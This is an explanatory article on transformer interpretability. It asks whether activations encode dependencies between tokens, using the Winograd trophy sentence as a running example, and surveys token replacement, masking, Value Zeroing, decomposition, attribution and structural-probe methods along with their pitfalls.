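# Whether transformer activations encode dependencies between tokens, and whether this explains errors

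## What does it mean for one token's activation to depend on another token?

The transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. Each layer updates these vectors with information from other positions. The vector at one position after a given layer is an activation.

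Because the updates mix information between positions, the activation at one token depends on other tokens. Researchers have asked whether these dependencies match those a competent reader would draw, and whether a mismatch explains why a model answers wrongly. In *A Lens into Interpretable Transformer Mistakes via Semantic Dependency*, Dong, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied BERT, GPT and LLaMA models and concluded that mistakes "often stem from specific tokens encoded with incorrect semantic dependencies". This is a causal claim, and its meaning depends heavily on how "dependency" is defined.

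A model might read "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big" and answer "the suitcase" when asked what was too big. The obvious diagnosis is that the model has linked "it" to the wrong noun. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, contains a slightly different version of this sentence and proposes such puzzles as an alternative to the Turing test. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Transformers have resolved most sentences of this kind correctly since about 2019, so the error here is hypothetical, but the example is useful because nobody disputes which noun "it" refers to.

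### From tokens to an answer

The model first splits the sentence into about fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. It then looks up a learned vector for each token, called an embedding. An embedding has 512 numbers in the original transformer and 768 in the smaller version of BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The embedding of "it" is the same in every sentence. The original transformer also adds a vector that marks each token's position, because word order would otherwise not affect the later steps.

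Each layer then adds two things to the vector at each position. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, write this compactly, leaving out a normalisation step:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention contribution + feed-forward contribution

Each layer adds to the old vector rather than overwriting it, so the activation at "it" after twenty layers is the embedding of "it" plus everything those layers have added. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) explains that this is also why a researcher can add or swap a vector at one layer and leave the rest of the computation alone.

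The feed-forward block processes each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix, with the same weights at every position. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention.

Attention computes three vectors from each position's activation: a query, a key and a value. To update "it", the model takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at every position, which gives one score per position. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write:

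Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

Suppose "it" could attend to only two tokens, "trophy" with a score of 2 and "suitcase" with a score of 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and 1/8.39, or about 0.12. "It" then receives 0.88 times the value vector of "trophy" plus 0.12 times that of "suitcase". Swapping the scores would swap the weights. A real model runs several such operations in parallel in each layer (eight in the original transformer), each with its own learned matrices.

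The softmax gives a weight above zero to every position a token can attend to, so almost every activation depends at least slightly on almost every token within its reach. It is therefore more useful to ask how much an activation depends on a token than whether it does. The weights also sum to 1, so changing one token's score changes the weights on the others. If another noun replaced "trophy" and scored 0 instead of 2, the weights would become 0.5 and 0.5, and "it" would receive about four times as much of "suitcase" as before, even though "suitcase" itself had not changed.

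The answer comes from the final layer, but from different positions in different models. A GPT- or LLaMA-type model multiplies the final-layer activation at the last position by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that copying that one activation from one run into another carries the prediction over completely. The final-layer activation at "it" has no effect on the answer to a later question, because each layer takes its input from the layer before it and no layer follows the last. In BERT, for questions about a passage, Devlin and colleagues score the final-layer activation of every passage token as a possible start of the answer, so the final vectors at "trophy" and "suitcase" directly determine the outcome. A finding about final-layer activations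 inside the passage is therefore much more relevant to the answer in BERT than in LLaMA.

### Encoders, decoders and what comes later in the text

The original transformer had an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. BERT keeps only the encoder, in which every token can draw on all the others. GPT and LLaMA keep only the decoder, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The decoder enforces this by setting the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) gives an equation in which the activation at position t is a function only of tokens 1 to t.

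In the trophy sentence, "it" is the tenth token and "big" the thirteenth, so a decoder's activation at "it" is identical at every layer if "big" is replaced with "small", even though the correct referent changes. A decoder therefore cannot encode the correct referent at "it" in both versions. Its activation there can favour one noun or represent both as candidates, but the correct referent can be determined only at the adjective or later, whereas BERT can encode it at the pronoun.

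A decoder's activations over a passage cannot depend on a question that comes after it. Placing the question first lets the passage's activations depend on the question, but the question's activations then cannot depend on the passage.

Ok and Lee measured how the order of the prompt affects accuracy on multiple-choice reading tests, using 21 decoders of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 69.3 per cent when the passage came before the question and answer options, but 54.5 per cent when it came after them, nearly the same as with no passage at all. The same change lowered the accuracy of a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 87.4 to 75.5 per cent. Models with an encoder for the whole prompt and a decoder for the answer lost only 2.3 points, and BERT and similar models lost almost nothing. The BERT result deserves little weight, because Ok and Lee liken it to the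 pattern in some small models that answered almost at random.

Their direct manipulations are better evidence. When they kept the passage first but cut the options' attention to it, accuracy fell to 42.5 per cent. Repeating the options after the passage, in the unfavourable order, won back 8.2 points. (Repeating text is a common remedy for this limit of decoders, and *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) explores another, letting attention run in both directions.)

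Placing the passage before the question works better, even though the passage's activations then cannot depend on the question. So this kind of independence need not ruin the answer. The causal mask limits what an activation can contain, but later positions can still attend to the passage and the question together.

### Four senses of "A depends on B"

With the machinery in place, "the activation at 'it' depends on 'trophy'" can mean at least four things.

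In linguistics, Dong and colleagues define semantic dependency as a relation in which the meaning of one word depends on another. Linguists often draw such relations as a graph with words as nodes and links such as agent (who acts) and patient (who or what is acted on). Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GiLT*, train models on three schemes for drawing these graphs, which differ even in what the root of a sentence's graph represents. In any scheme, the links are properties of the sentence and would exist without a model.

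Counterfactual dependence is a property of a particular model. The activation at token A depends on token B in this sense if it changes when B is replaced and everything else stays the same. Token replacement measures the size of that change.

One token's activation can also depend on another token in the sense that an observer can recover information about the other token from it. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a model's activations while the model stays unchanged. If a probe can predict from the activation at "it" that the earlier noun was "trophy", then "trophy" is recoverable from that activation. Probes usually map activations to properties, though *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues for also mapping properties to activations.

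The last sense is use, which means the model draws on B's information at A when it produces its answer. Showing this requires an intervention, in which a researcher deliberately changes the model's input, activations, attention or weights to see the effect.

In the trophy sentence, which noun "it" refers to depends on "big", so a linguist would connect the two words. But in a decoder, replacing "big" cannot change the activation at "it", because "big" comes later in the sentence. It is more common for an activation to depend on a word without such a linguistic connection. Changing "suitcase" to "drawer" will shift the activation at "it" in almost any model, including one that correctly answers "the trophy". A model has to use information about both nouns to choose between them, so dependence on the wrong noun does not prove an error.

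An activation can also depend counterfactually on a token without containing enough information to identify it. Suppose "trophy" in the two-token example, and any noun that replaced it, had a value vector of zero. Replacing "trophy" with a noun that has a different attention score would still change the activation at "it", because the weight on "suitcase" would change. But any two nouns with the same score would produce exactly the same activation, so no probe could tell them apart.

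Conversely, suppose a researcher trains a probe on many sentences about luggage in which the thing that does not fit is usually "too big". The probe may predict "big" quite well from a decoder's activation at "it", because the earlier words make "big" likely, even though "big" comes later and had no influence on that activation. Ok and Lee prove that a decoder's activation holds no information about later text when the earlier tokens are fixed, but across a varied collection of sentences, the beginning of a sentence does predict its end.

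Research on errors most often goes wrong by confusing what a probe can read with what the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT's activations just before word prediction, then deleted the directions in the vectors that the probes relied on. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 per cent. Deleting information about broad parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) reduced accuracy to 62 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90 per cent. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that earlier layers may have used the phrase information, but the model did not need it just before word prediction.

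Timing can produce the same gap. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives the example of a man who goes fishing and walks to the bank, followed by a question about whether he can use a cash machine there. To answer correctly, the model has to add the fishing context to the activation at "bank" before the question's tokens read from it. If the context is added a few layers late, the activation depends on it and a probe may find it, but the question's tokens have already read from "bank" without it.

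Use is the least independent of the four, since a model cannot use information that is absent. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use, although a simple probe can miss information that the model uses. Use does not require the link a linguist would draw, however. If the activation at "it" carries mostly "suitcase" and the last position relies on that, the model uses a link that no linguist would draw, which is the failure the obvious diagnosis assumes. But the last position could also read "trophy", "fit" and "big" directly and bypass "it", so the model could answer correctly even if the activation at "it" were wrong.

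Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that if intervening on a component changes the output, this shows that the component matters but not what it does, partly because other components can compensate for the damage.

Without an intervention, a confounder, a third factor, may influence both the measured dependency and the correctness of the answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that Llama 2 models gave a basketball player's year of birth correctly more often when they attended more to the player's name. The models also did better on famous players, and the attention weights alone predicted how famous a player was, so fame might produce both the strong attention and the right answer. The trophy sentence may have a similar problem, since it has been on the web for years. If the puzzle was in a model's training data, that could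 explain both a clear link from "it" to "trophy" and a correct answer.

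## How does replacing a token show which activations depend on it?

Counterfactual dependence is the easiest of the four senses of "A depends on B" to measure. A researcher replaces a token and compares the activations before and after. Dong and colleagues use this general approach to look for semantic dependencies, analysing how activations shift when the meaning of the input changes.

A precise version needs a stated set of alternatives for the replaced token. Call the sentence x, the token i, the set of alternatives R, and the final-layer activation at position j hⱼ. The dependence of position j on token i is then:

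D(j, i) = average over every r in R of d( hⱼ(x), hⱼ(x with r in place of token i) )

Here d is a distance between two vectors. A common choice is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

### The trophy sentence with numbers

Take "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big" again, and suppose that an activation had two entries instead of hundreds or thousands. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The activation at "it" starts at (0.8, 0.6). Replacing "trophy" with "statue" moves it to (0.6, 0.8), and replacing "suitcase" with "drawer" moves it to (0, 1). These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine is simply the dot product:

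- "trophy" replaced: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, a distance of 0.04
- "suitcase" replaced: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, a distance of 0.40

The activation at "it" depends ten times as much on "suitcase" as on "trophy", so by this measure the model ties "it" to the suitcase. A competent reader would tie "it" to the trophy, so what "it" refers to would change if "statue" replaced "trophy", but not if "drawer" replaced "suitcase".

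So far R has held one replacement word for each noun. If we added "box" as a second replacement for "suitcase", and it moved the activation at "it" only to (0.6, 0.8), the average for "suitcase" would fall to 0.22, about five times the figure for "trophy".

Each run gives the shifts at every position, so mapping all fourteen tokens with ten replacements each takes 141 runs, including the original. In a decoder, the causal mask prevents a token from affecting earlier positions, so if replacing "big" changes the activation at "it", there is an error in the code.

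The rest of the sentence and the model's weights stay the same, so any shift in the activation must come from the replacement. A confounder such as a player's fame cannot produce a shift within a single controlled comparison.

A shift in the activations at "it" doesn't show that the model took "it" to mean the suitcase. "Drawer" differs from "suitcase" in how common it is, what topics it suggests and what would fit inside it, and any of these differences could cause the shift. The shift may also not affect the answer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two rewrites can both move activations a long way while only one changes the answer, because the direction of the movement matters as well as its size.

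### Choices that change the result

The measured effect of replacing a token depends a good deal on the replacement word. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) replaced each of twelve tokens per prompt twice, with two random words of the same class, and measured how much the answer's score changed. It used 576 short prompts and Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of up to 4 billion parameters. The token rankings from the two replacements correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the dataset, and at 0.29 to 0.44 among tokens with little effect on the answer. Changing the replacement word thus tends to preserve strong dependencies but often not weak ones. Shifts in activations may be more or less noisy than shifts in answer scores, but a map of them built from one replacement per token also deserves suspicion.

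Averaging over several replacements makes the results more consistent. If the results of two single replacements correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) between two averages of k replacements each. With ten replacements per average, a correlation of 0.59 rises to about 0.94, and one of 0.29 rises to about 0.80. Jin and colleagues treat the formula only as a rough guide because they use rank correlations.

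But averaging cannot remove a systematic difference between the sets of alternatives. If the replacements for "trophy" are near-synonyms and those for "suitcase" are random nouns, "suitcase" will appear to matter more whatever the model does with "it". Choosing the closest word does not fully solve this. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced tokens in the input to a BERT film-review classifier with the vocabulary item whose embedding was closest by cosine similarity. Rare tokens still caused larger shifts than common ones, while punctuation marks and numbers usually caused the smallest. Conti and colleagues suggest this is because common words have close substitutes, while rare words have poorly trained embeddings and carry more of a sentence's meaning.

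These shifts were measured at the embedding layer, before any attention, where a replacement affects only its own position. So the finding concerns how far a rare word lies from its nearest neighbour, not how other tokens depend on it. It still matters for measuring dependence, because a larger change to one token's embedding tends to produce larger changes at other positions. Suppose replacing "trophy" moved its own embedding by 0.5 and replacing "suitcase" moved its own by 1.0. Dividing the shifts at "it" by these amounts gives 0.08 and 0.40, which reduces the gap from tenfold to fivefold. This correction is approximate, because a transformer's activations don't change in proportion to its input.

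The result can also depend on the distance measure. In the trophy example, the Euclidean distances (the straight-line distances between the vectors' end points) are 0.28 and 0.89, so they differ about threefold instead of tenfold. Changing the measure can even reverse the order. If replacing "trophy" had doubled the vector to (1.6, 1.2), the cosine distance would be 0, because the direction is the same, but the Euclidean distance would be 1, more than for "suitcase". In practice, similar measures often agree. Conti and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the size of a shift: the sum of the changes in all entries, the Euclidean distance and the largest change in any one entry. Nearly the same tokens were least disruptive under all three, with correlations of 0.99.

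The choice of layer has a larger effect. Conti and colleagues took the five least disruptive replacements in each of 500 reviews and measured the distance between the original and altered text at each of the model's twelve layers. The average distance grew with depth, then fell at the last layer. They conclude that deeper layers mix information from different tokens more thoroughly, and that the distance fell because the last layer specialises in classifying reviews. In one review, the activation at "ashamed" stayed closest to the embedding of "ashamed" through layer 9, but by layer 11 that embedding was not among the five nearest. The growth in distance is weaker evidence of mixing than it seems, because a distance for the whole text combines the change at the replaced token with the changes everywhere else. Measuring each position separately, as D does, avoids this problem.

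In a decoder, the final layer may also be too late to measure the shift. Jin and colleagues treated attention weights as conductances in an electrical network and traced the path of least resistance from each token to the position that produces the answer. On their synthetic look-up tasks, the path from the token that held the answer usually crossed to that position at layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller Qwen3 models. They have not used an intervention to test whether the information crosses at that layer. If it does, a shift that first appears at a passage token in layer 25 cannot affect the answer by that route.

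Activations at some tokens shift after almost any change to the text, which makes raw shifts hard to compare between positions. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) put each of 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and compared the word's activations across the resulting sentences, using ten models from BERT to Qwen3.6-27B. Activations varied more for words that carry little information on their own, such as pronouns, than for specific or rare words such as "Newton". A shift of 0.04 at "it" may therefore be ordinary, even if the same shift would be unusual at a word whose activations vary less.

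One remedy is to divide each shift by the position's average shift over replacements of all the other tokens. Suppose the average shift is 0.20 at "it" and 0.02 at "fit", and replacing "trophy" shifts both by 0.04. The normalised shifts are 0.2 for "it" and 2 for "fit", so "trophy" has an unusually strong effect on "fit" and an unusually weak one on "it". Normalising doesn't change how "trophy" and "suitcase" compare at "it", because both shifts are divided by the same number. Some of a pronoun's shift is also meaningful. Cho and colleagues found that nouns such as "student" changed the activation at "who" in ways that affected the output more than their changes at "which" did.

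Replacing a word is harder when it spans several tokens. If a model splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case", replacing only one piece may leave a non-word. Replacing the whole word with a one-token noun moves every later token one position earlier, so part of the change in activations at "it" comes from its new position. Researchers can choose replacements with the same number of tokens, or do as Jin and colleagues did and keep only Wikipedia questions whose answer was a single token.

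### Masking two tokens

BERT offers an alternative to choosing replacement words, because it learned during training to fill in a special mask token. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, used this to measure the effect of one word on the prediction of another. To find the effect of "trophy" on "it", they would first mask "it" and record the activation at that position. They would then mask "trophy" as well, run the model again and take the distance between the two activations at "it":

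impact of j on i = d( hᵢ(x with i masked), hᵢ(x with i and j masked) )

With "it" masked, the activation there has to draw on the surrounding words, so the identity of "it" cannot obscure their influence. Repeating this for every pair gives a table of impacts. The fourteen-token sentence needs 105 runs, one for each token masked alone and one for each pair masked together. When BERT splits a word into pieces, Wu and colleagues mask all the pieces together and average the impact over the pieces of the affected word.

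Wu and colleagues used the tables to build grammatical trees. An algorithm was given the correct root and chose the tree with the greatest total impact and no crossing links. On 7,422 sentences of at most ten words, it attached 58.6 per cent of words to the word given in the human annotation. The same procedure scored 16.9 per cent on a BERT with random weights, so training made a difference. But attaching every word to the next one scored 49.5 per cent. On 1,000 sentences without the length limit, the method scored 41.7 per cent and the next-word rule 35.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that the dependencies BERT had learned were mostly simple and local.

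The scores above use Euclidean distance. When Wu and colleagues instead used the drop in the probability of the masked word, the method scored 52.7 per cent on the short sentences and 34.1 on the others, slightly below the simple rule. The choice of distance therefore determined whether BERT appeared to capture more grammar than a rule that uses none. The difference between measures is much bigger here than the one Conti and colleagues found, probably because the probability of one word discards most of the activation, while their three measures all use the whole vector.

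Some disagreements with the annotation are matters of convention. For example, the annotators chose "Sunday" as the head of "on Sunday", while the method chooses "on", as another established scheme does. But in *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, Buder-Gröndahl (2024) compared the structures from BERT with Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, and found several major discrepancies with no counterpart in linguistic theory. A strong impact between two words is therefore poor evidence that BERT represents the grammatical link a linguist would draw between them.

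The method does not transfer directly to GPT or LLaMA because these models were trained without a mask token. Inserting one would be like replacing the original token with any other out-of-place word.

### Removing a token inside the model

Replacing or masking an input token changes the information it supplies, but can also change the weights on other tokens. In the two-token example, replacing "trophy" also raised the weight on "suitcase" from 0.12 to 0.5, so part of the shift at "it" came from "suitcase". *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) considers ablation of input tokens an unreliable way to study mixing for this reason.

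Value Zeroing works inside one layer at a time. It sets one token's value vector to zero in all of that layer's attention operations but keeps every query and key, so the attention weights don't change. It then computes the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block, and measures the cosine distance between the new and original activations. If the token is "trophy", the attention weight from "it" to "trophy" is still 0.88, but "trophy" contributes nothing to "it", while "suitcase" still contributes with a weight of 0.12.

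Value Zeroing measures what a token supplies separately from how it competes for attention, so it misses the effects of that competition. In the earlier example where "trophy" has a value vector of zero, Value Zeroing would find exactly zero dependence, while token replacement could still find some. Neither result would be wrong, because the methods measure different kinds of dependence.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which a single cue decides the correct word. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", only "pictures" shows that the gap needs "do" rather than "does". BERT usually chose correctly, so its activation at the gap should depend on the cue. Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than competing methods did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. In layers where Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight, a probe also tended to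 distinguish singular from plural better, with a correlation of about 0.65. Changing the distance measure made no noticeable difference to these results. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest this is because the method only compares a token's activation with another version of the same activation.

The scores agreed less closely with the model's answers. The researchers combined the scores across layers and compared them with how much the probability of the correct word dropped when they blanked out each input token. The correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after further training on the task. These correlations were the highest among the methods compared, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. The researchers tested only encoders.

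*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) splits a decoder's final-layer activation at a position into one vector for each input token so far, plus a remainder for the model's fixed bias terms. This doesn't change the model's computation, and the parts add up exactly to the original activation.

The split starts at the embeddings, where each position contains only its own token's vector. Every layer then updates each token's part separately, with quantities recorded from the original run:

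1. Normalisation divides each part by the scale of the whole activation.
2. Attention combines the parts from different positions using the original weights.
3. In the feed-forward block, each part passes through the straight line that touches the activation function at its original input. The slope multiplies each part, and the constant goes into the remainder.

The sum is exact, but a token's part is not the same as the effect of removing that token. Suppose a feed-forward unit receives 5 from "trophy" and −2 from "suitcase", and sets negative totals to zero. Its input and output are both 3, and the method splits the output into 5 and −2. Without "trophy", the input would be −2 and the output 0. The output would therefore fall by 3, not 5, because the recorded slope holds only near the original input.

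Oh and Schuler used the parts to measure which earlier words matter most for predicting the next one. They subtracted a token's part from the scores for the next word and measured the fall in the log probability of the word that actually followed. In a decoder with about 125 million parameters, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. The best predictor of a word's importance was collocation, the tendency of words such as "wedding" and "groom" to occur together. Grammatical dependency added less, and whether the two words referred to the same thing added very little. The fit of the statistical model improved by more than 9,000 units of log-likelihood for the two measures of collocation, 1,982 for grammar and 26 for shared reference. Much larger models may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that every strong dependence is a grammatical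 or referential link.

### Leave-one-out and its approximations

Leave-one-out attribution applies the same idea to the output instead of an activation. It removes token i from the input x and computes f(x) − f(x without i), where f is the score of the model's prediction. This needs one run per token. Jin and colleagues similarly replaced every token of a short Wikipedia prompt, which took 4.4 seconds with the smaller model and 11.4 seconds with the larger, and this is slow over thousands of long documents.

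Researchers have therefore looked for approximations that need only one run. The path of least resistance, which takes about a millisecond to compute, correlated at 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects of replacement. Attention flow, an older method that adds up all the routes through the network, mostly ranked tokens by position, because earlier tokens have more routes to the answer. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked them in exact order from earliest to latest. In a 28-layer model, 28 routes lead to the answer from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back.

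Relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the model, dividing it among the inputs of each operation so that the total stays the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses multiplication to show how this can go wrong. In 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, setting any number to zero lowers the result by 24, so leave-one-out gives each number 24. A common propagation rule splits relevance equally between two factors. The numbers then receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4), even though the function is the same.

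You et al. then compared two versions of relevance propagation in BERT. The first passes relevance through both the attention weights and the value vectors. On short film-review sentences, its scores had a correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out scores. The second treats the attention weights as constants, much as Value Zeroing does, and its correlation was 0.52. On full-length reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. Even the better version only roughly approximates the effect of removing tokens.

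Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. You et al. removed tokens cumulatively, once from the most relevant to the least and once in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two effects on the prediction. A wider gap means that a method ranks tokens better. On the short sentences, leave-one-out scored 0.78, close to the 0.83 and 0.79 of the two propagation methods. On full reviews it scored 3.14, against 6.36 and 6.75. A likely reason is redundancy. If a review calls a film both "awful" and "dreadful", removing either word alone changes little. Replacing one token at a time has the same weakness. If a passage mentions the trophy twice, replacing one mention may barely change the activation at "it", and only replacing both would reveal the dependence.

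## What can a probe show about links between tokens?

Replacing a token shows that activations elsewhere depend on it, but not what relation the dependence reflects. A probe starts from the relation. The researcher picks a kind of link, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and tests whether the probe can find it in the activations. (Other probes recover a token's own identity or predict whether an answer will be correct.)

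Training a probe for grammatical links takes a treebank, a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked the word that each word depends on, called its head. In the trophy sentence, the head of "it" is "big" and the head of "trophy" is "fit". The researcher runs the sentences through the model and saves the activations. A common design, the bilinear probe, then scores every word j as a possible head of word i:

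score(i, j) = hⱼᵀ A hᵢ

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the matrix A to give the marked heads high probabilities. The probe's accuracy is the percentage of words in new sentences for which it picks the right head.

The probe receives both tokens' activations at once, so a correct prediction does not prove that either activation encodes the link. One may encode only that its word is a pronoun, and the other only that its word is an adjective. If pronouns in the treebank often depend on adjectives, the probe can predict the link from the parts of speech alone.

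### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, left the probe much less room to work things out. They tested whether distances between activations match distances in the whole parse tree, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Their probe is a single matrix B, which gives this squared distance:

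d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

This is the ordinary squared distance between the two vectors after B transforms them. Training adjusts B to minimise the average gap between d² and the tree distance over all pairs of words.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that accompanies the paper, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four. Suppose the activations had three entries, with invented values of (0, 0, 2) for "was", (1, 0, 5) for "chef" and (1, 1.73, 2) for "store". The squared distance from "was" is then 10 to "chef" and 4 to "store", so the wrong noun is closer. If B drops the third entry, these distances become 1 and 4, and the squared distance between "chef" and "store" becomes 3, all of which match the tree.

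Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link were a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words would equal the number of links on the path between them.

Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by joining the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counting the links that matched the annotation, ignoring direction. The probe recovered 82.5 per cent of links from layer 15 of the 24-layer BERT-large, 79.8 per cent from layer 7 of the smaller BERT, and 77.0 per cent from ELMo, an older recurrent network. Joining each word to the next scored 48.9 per cent, and the best baseline, a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings, scored 59.8 per cent. B needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with BERT-large's 1,024, so the tree takes up a small part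 of the activation.

These are strong results for grammar, but they don't show what "it" refers to. The trophy sentence has the same parse tree whether it ends in "big" or "small", so even a perfect structural probe would give the same distances from "it" to the two nouns, although the referent changes. The parse tree may leave out the links that matter most for wrong answers.

The score also depends on the probe's design. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a conventional parser that had the same number of parameters, and the parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links in English. A probe may therefore score low only because it assumes the wrong geometry.

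### Control tasks

A high score can also mislead, because a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input, including a task the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this ability by training the same probe on a task with random labels.

As a control task for dependency links, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. If "trophy" was assigned the third rule, its "head" was the final word of every sentence it appeared in. Nothing in English predicts these rules, so the probe can only memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real dependency links minus its accuracy on the control task.

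With default settings, a bilinear probe on ELMo's first layer found 89.0 per cent of real heads and 82.4 per cent of random ones, a selectivity of only 6.6 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer found 92.3 per cent of real heads but 93.0 per cent of random ones, so its extra accuracy on real heads is poor evidence about ELMo. Randomly blanking 40 per cent of the bilinear probe's inputs during training (dropout) raised its selectivity to 16.7 points without lowering its accuracy on real heads. Dropout did little for the neural-network probes, whose selectivity improved more with stronger penalties on large weights.

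A high control score shows that a probe could have memorised a lot, not that it did so on the real task. A word's true head changes from sentence to sentence, so a memorised rule for each word cannot supply it alone, though facts about words combined with word order may go a long way. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe does better on a related check. On ELMo's context-free word embeddings it recovered only 26.8 per cent of links, so it cannot build a parse tree out of word identity. (Those embeddings also lack word order, which makes the check easier to pass.)

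### Grammar without meaning

Control tasks do not rule out that a probe detects associations between words instead of grammar. "Chef", "baked" and "pizza" are related in meaning, and they also tend to be grammatically linked. If BERT places related words close together, a probe could recover many correct links from that alone. This is plausible, since Oh and Schuler found that a decoder's predictions relied more on words that tend to occur together than on grammatical dependencies.

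Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on grammatical but meaningless ones full of invented words with English endings, such as "povicated" in place of "enjoyed". A probe that relies only on grammar should do equally well on both.

They used two probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). The first was trained to predict the tree itself, and the share of links it recovered was 15.4 percentage points lower on average across the three models. On BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. They scored the second, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below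 the 0.584 from joining each word to the next.

Invented words are unfamiliar to the model as well as meaningless, so unfamiliarity may cause some of the drop. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak therefore swapped in real words of the same grammatical category that rarely occur together. For example, "The chef baked the tastiest pizza" becomes "The desk considered the sincerest airplane". The structural probe's score on BERT fell from 76.4 to 52.4 per cent across 500 sentences. On 68 sentences whose structure two human raters had confirmed, it fell from 78.2 to 56.6 per cent.

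The loss is large, leaving the scrambled scores not far above the 48.9 per cent that Hewitt and Manning got by linking adjacent words in text from the same treebank. Chervenak notes that the drop is bigger than the one with invented words, but the link counts in that comparison come from different probes, so it may be weak evidence about which kind of scrambling is worse.

Neither experiment shows that the models lack grammar, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out. A probe trained on ordinary text is likely to learn word associations because they improve its predictions there. A probe trained on nonsense might find grammatical information that the first did not need, but they had too few invented words to train one. The drops do undermine the use of a probe's score on ordinary text as a measure of how much grammar a model encodes.

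Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for sentences that probes get wrong, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The clearest problem was the distance between linked words. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a separation of only three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Links deep in the syntax tree were also hard, and at depth 10 the trained probe did about as well as raw distances between activations.

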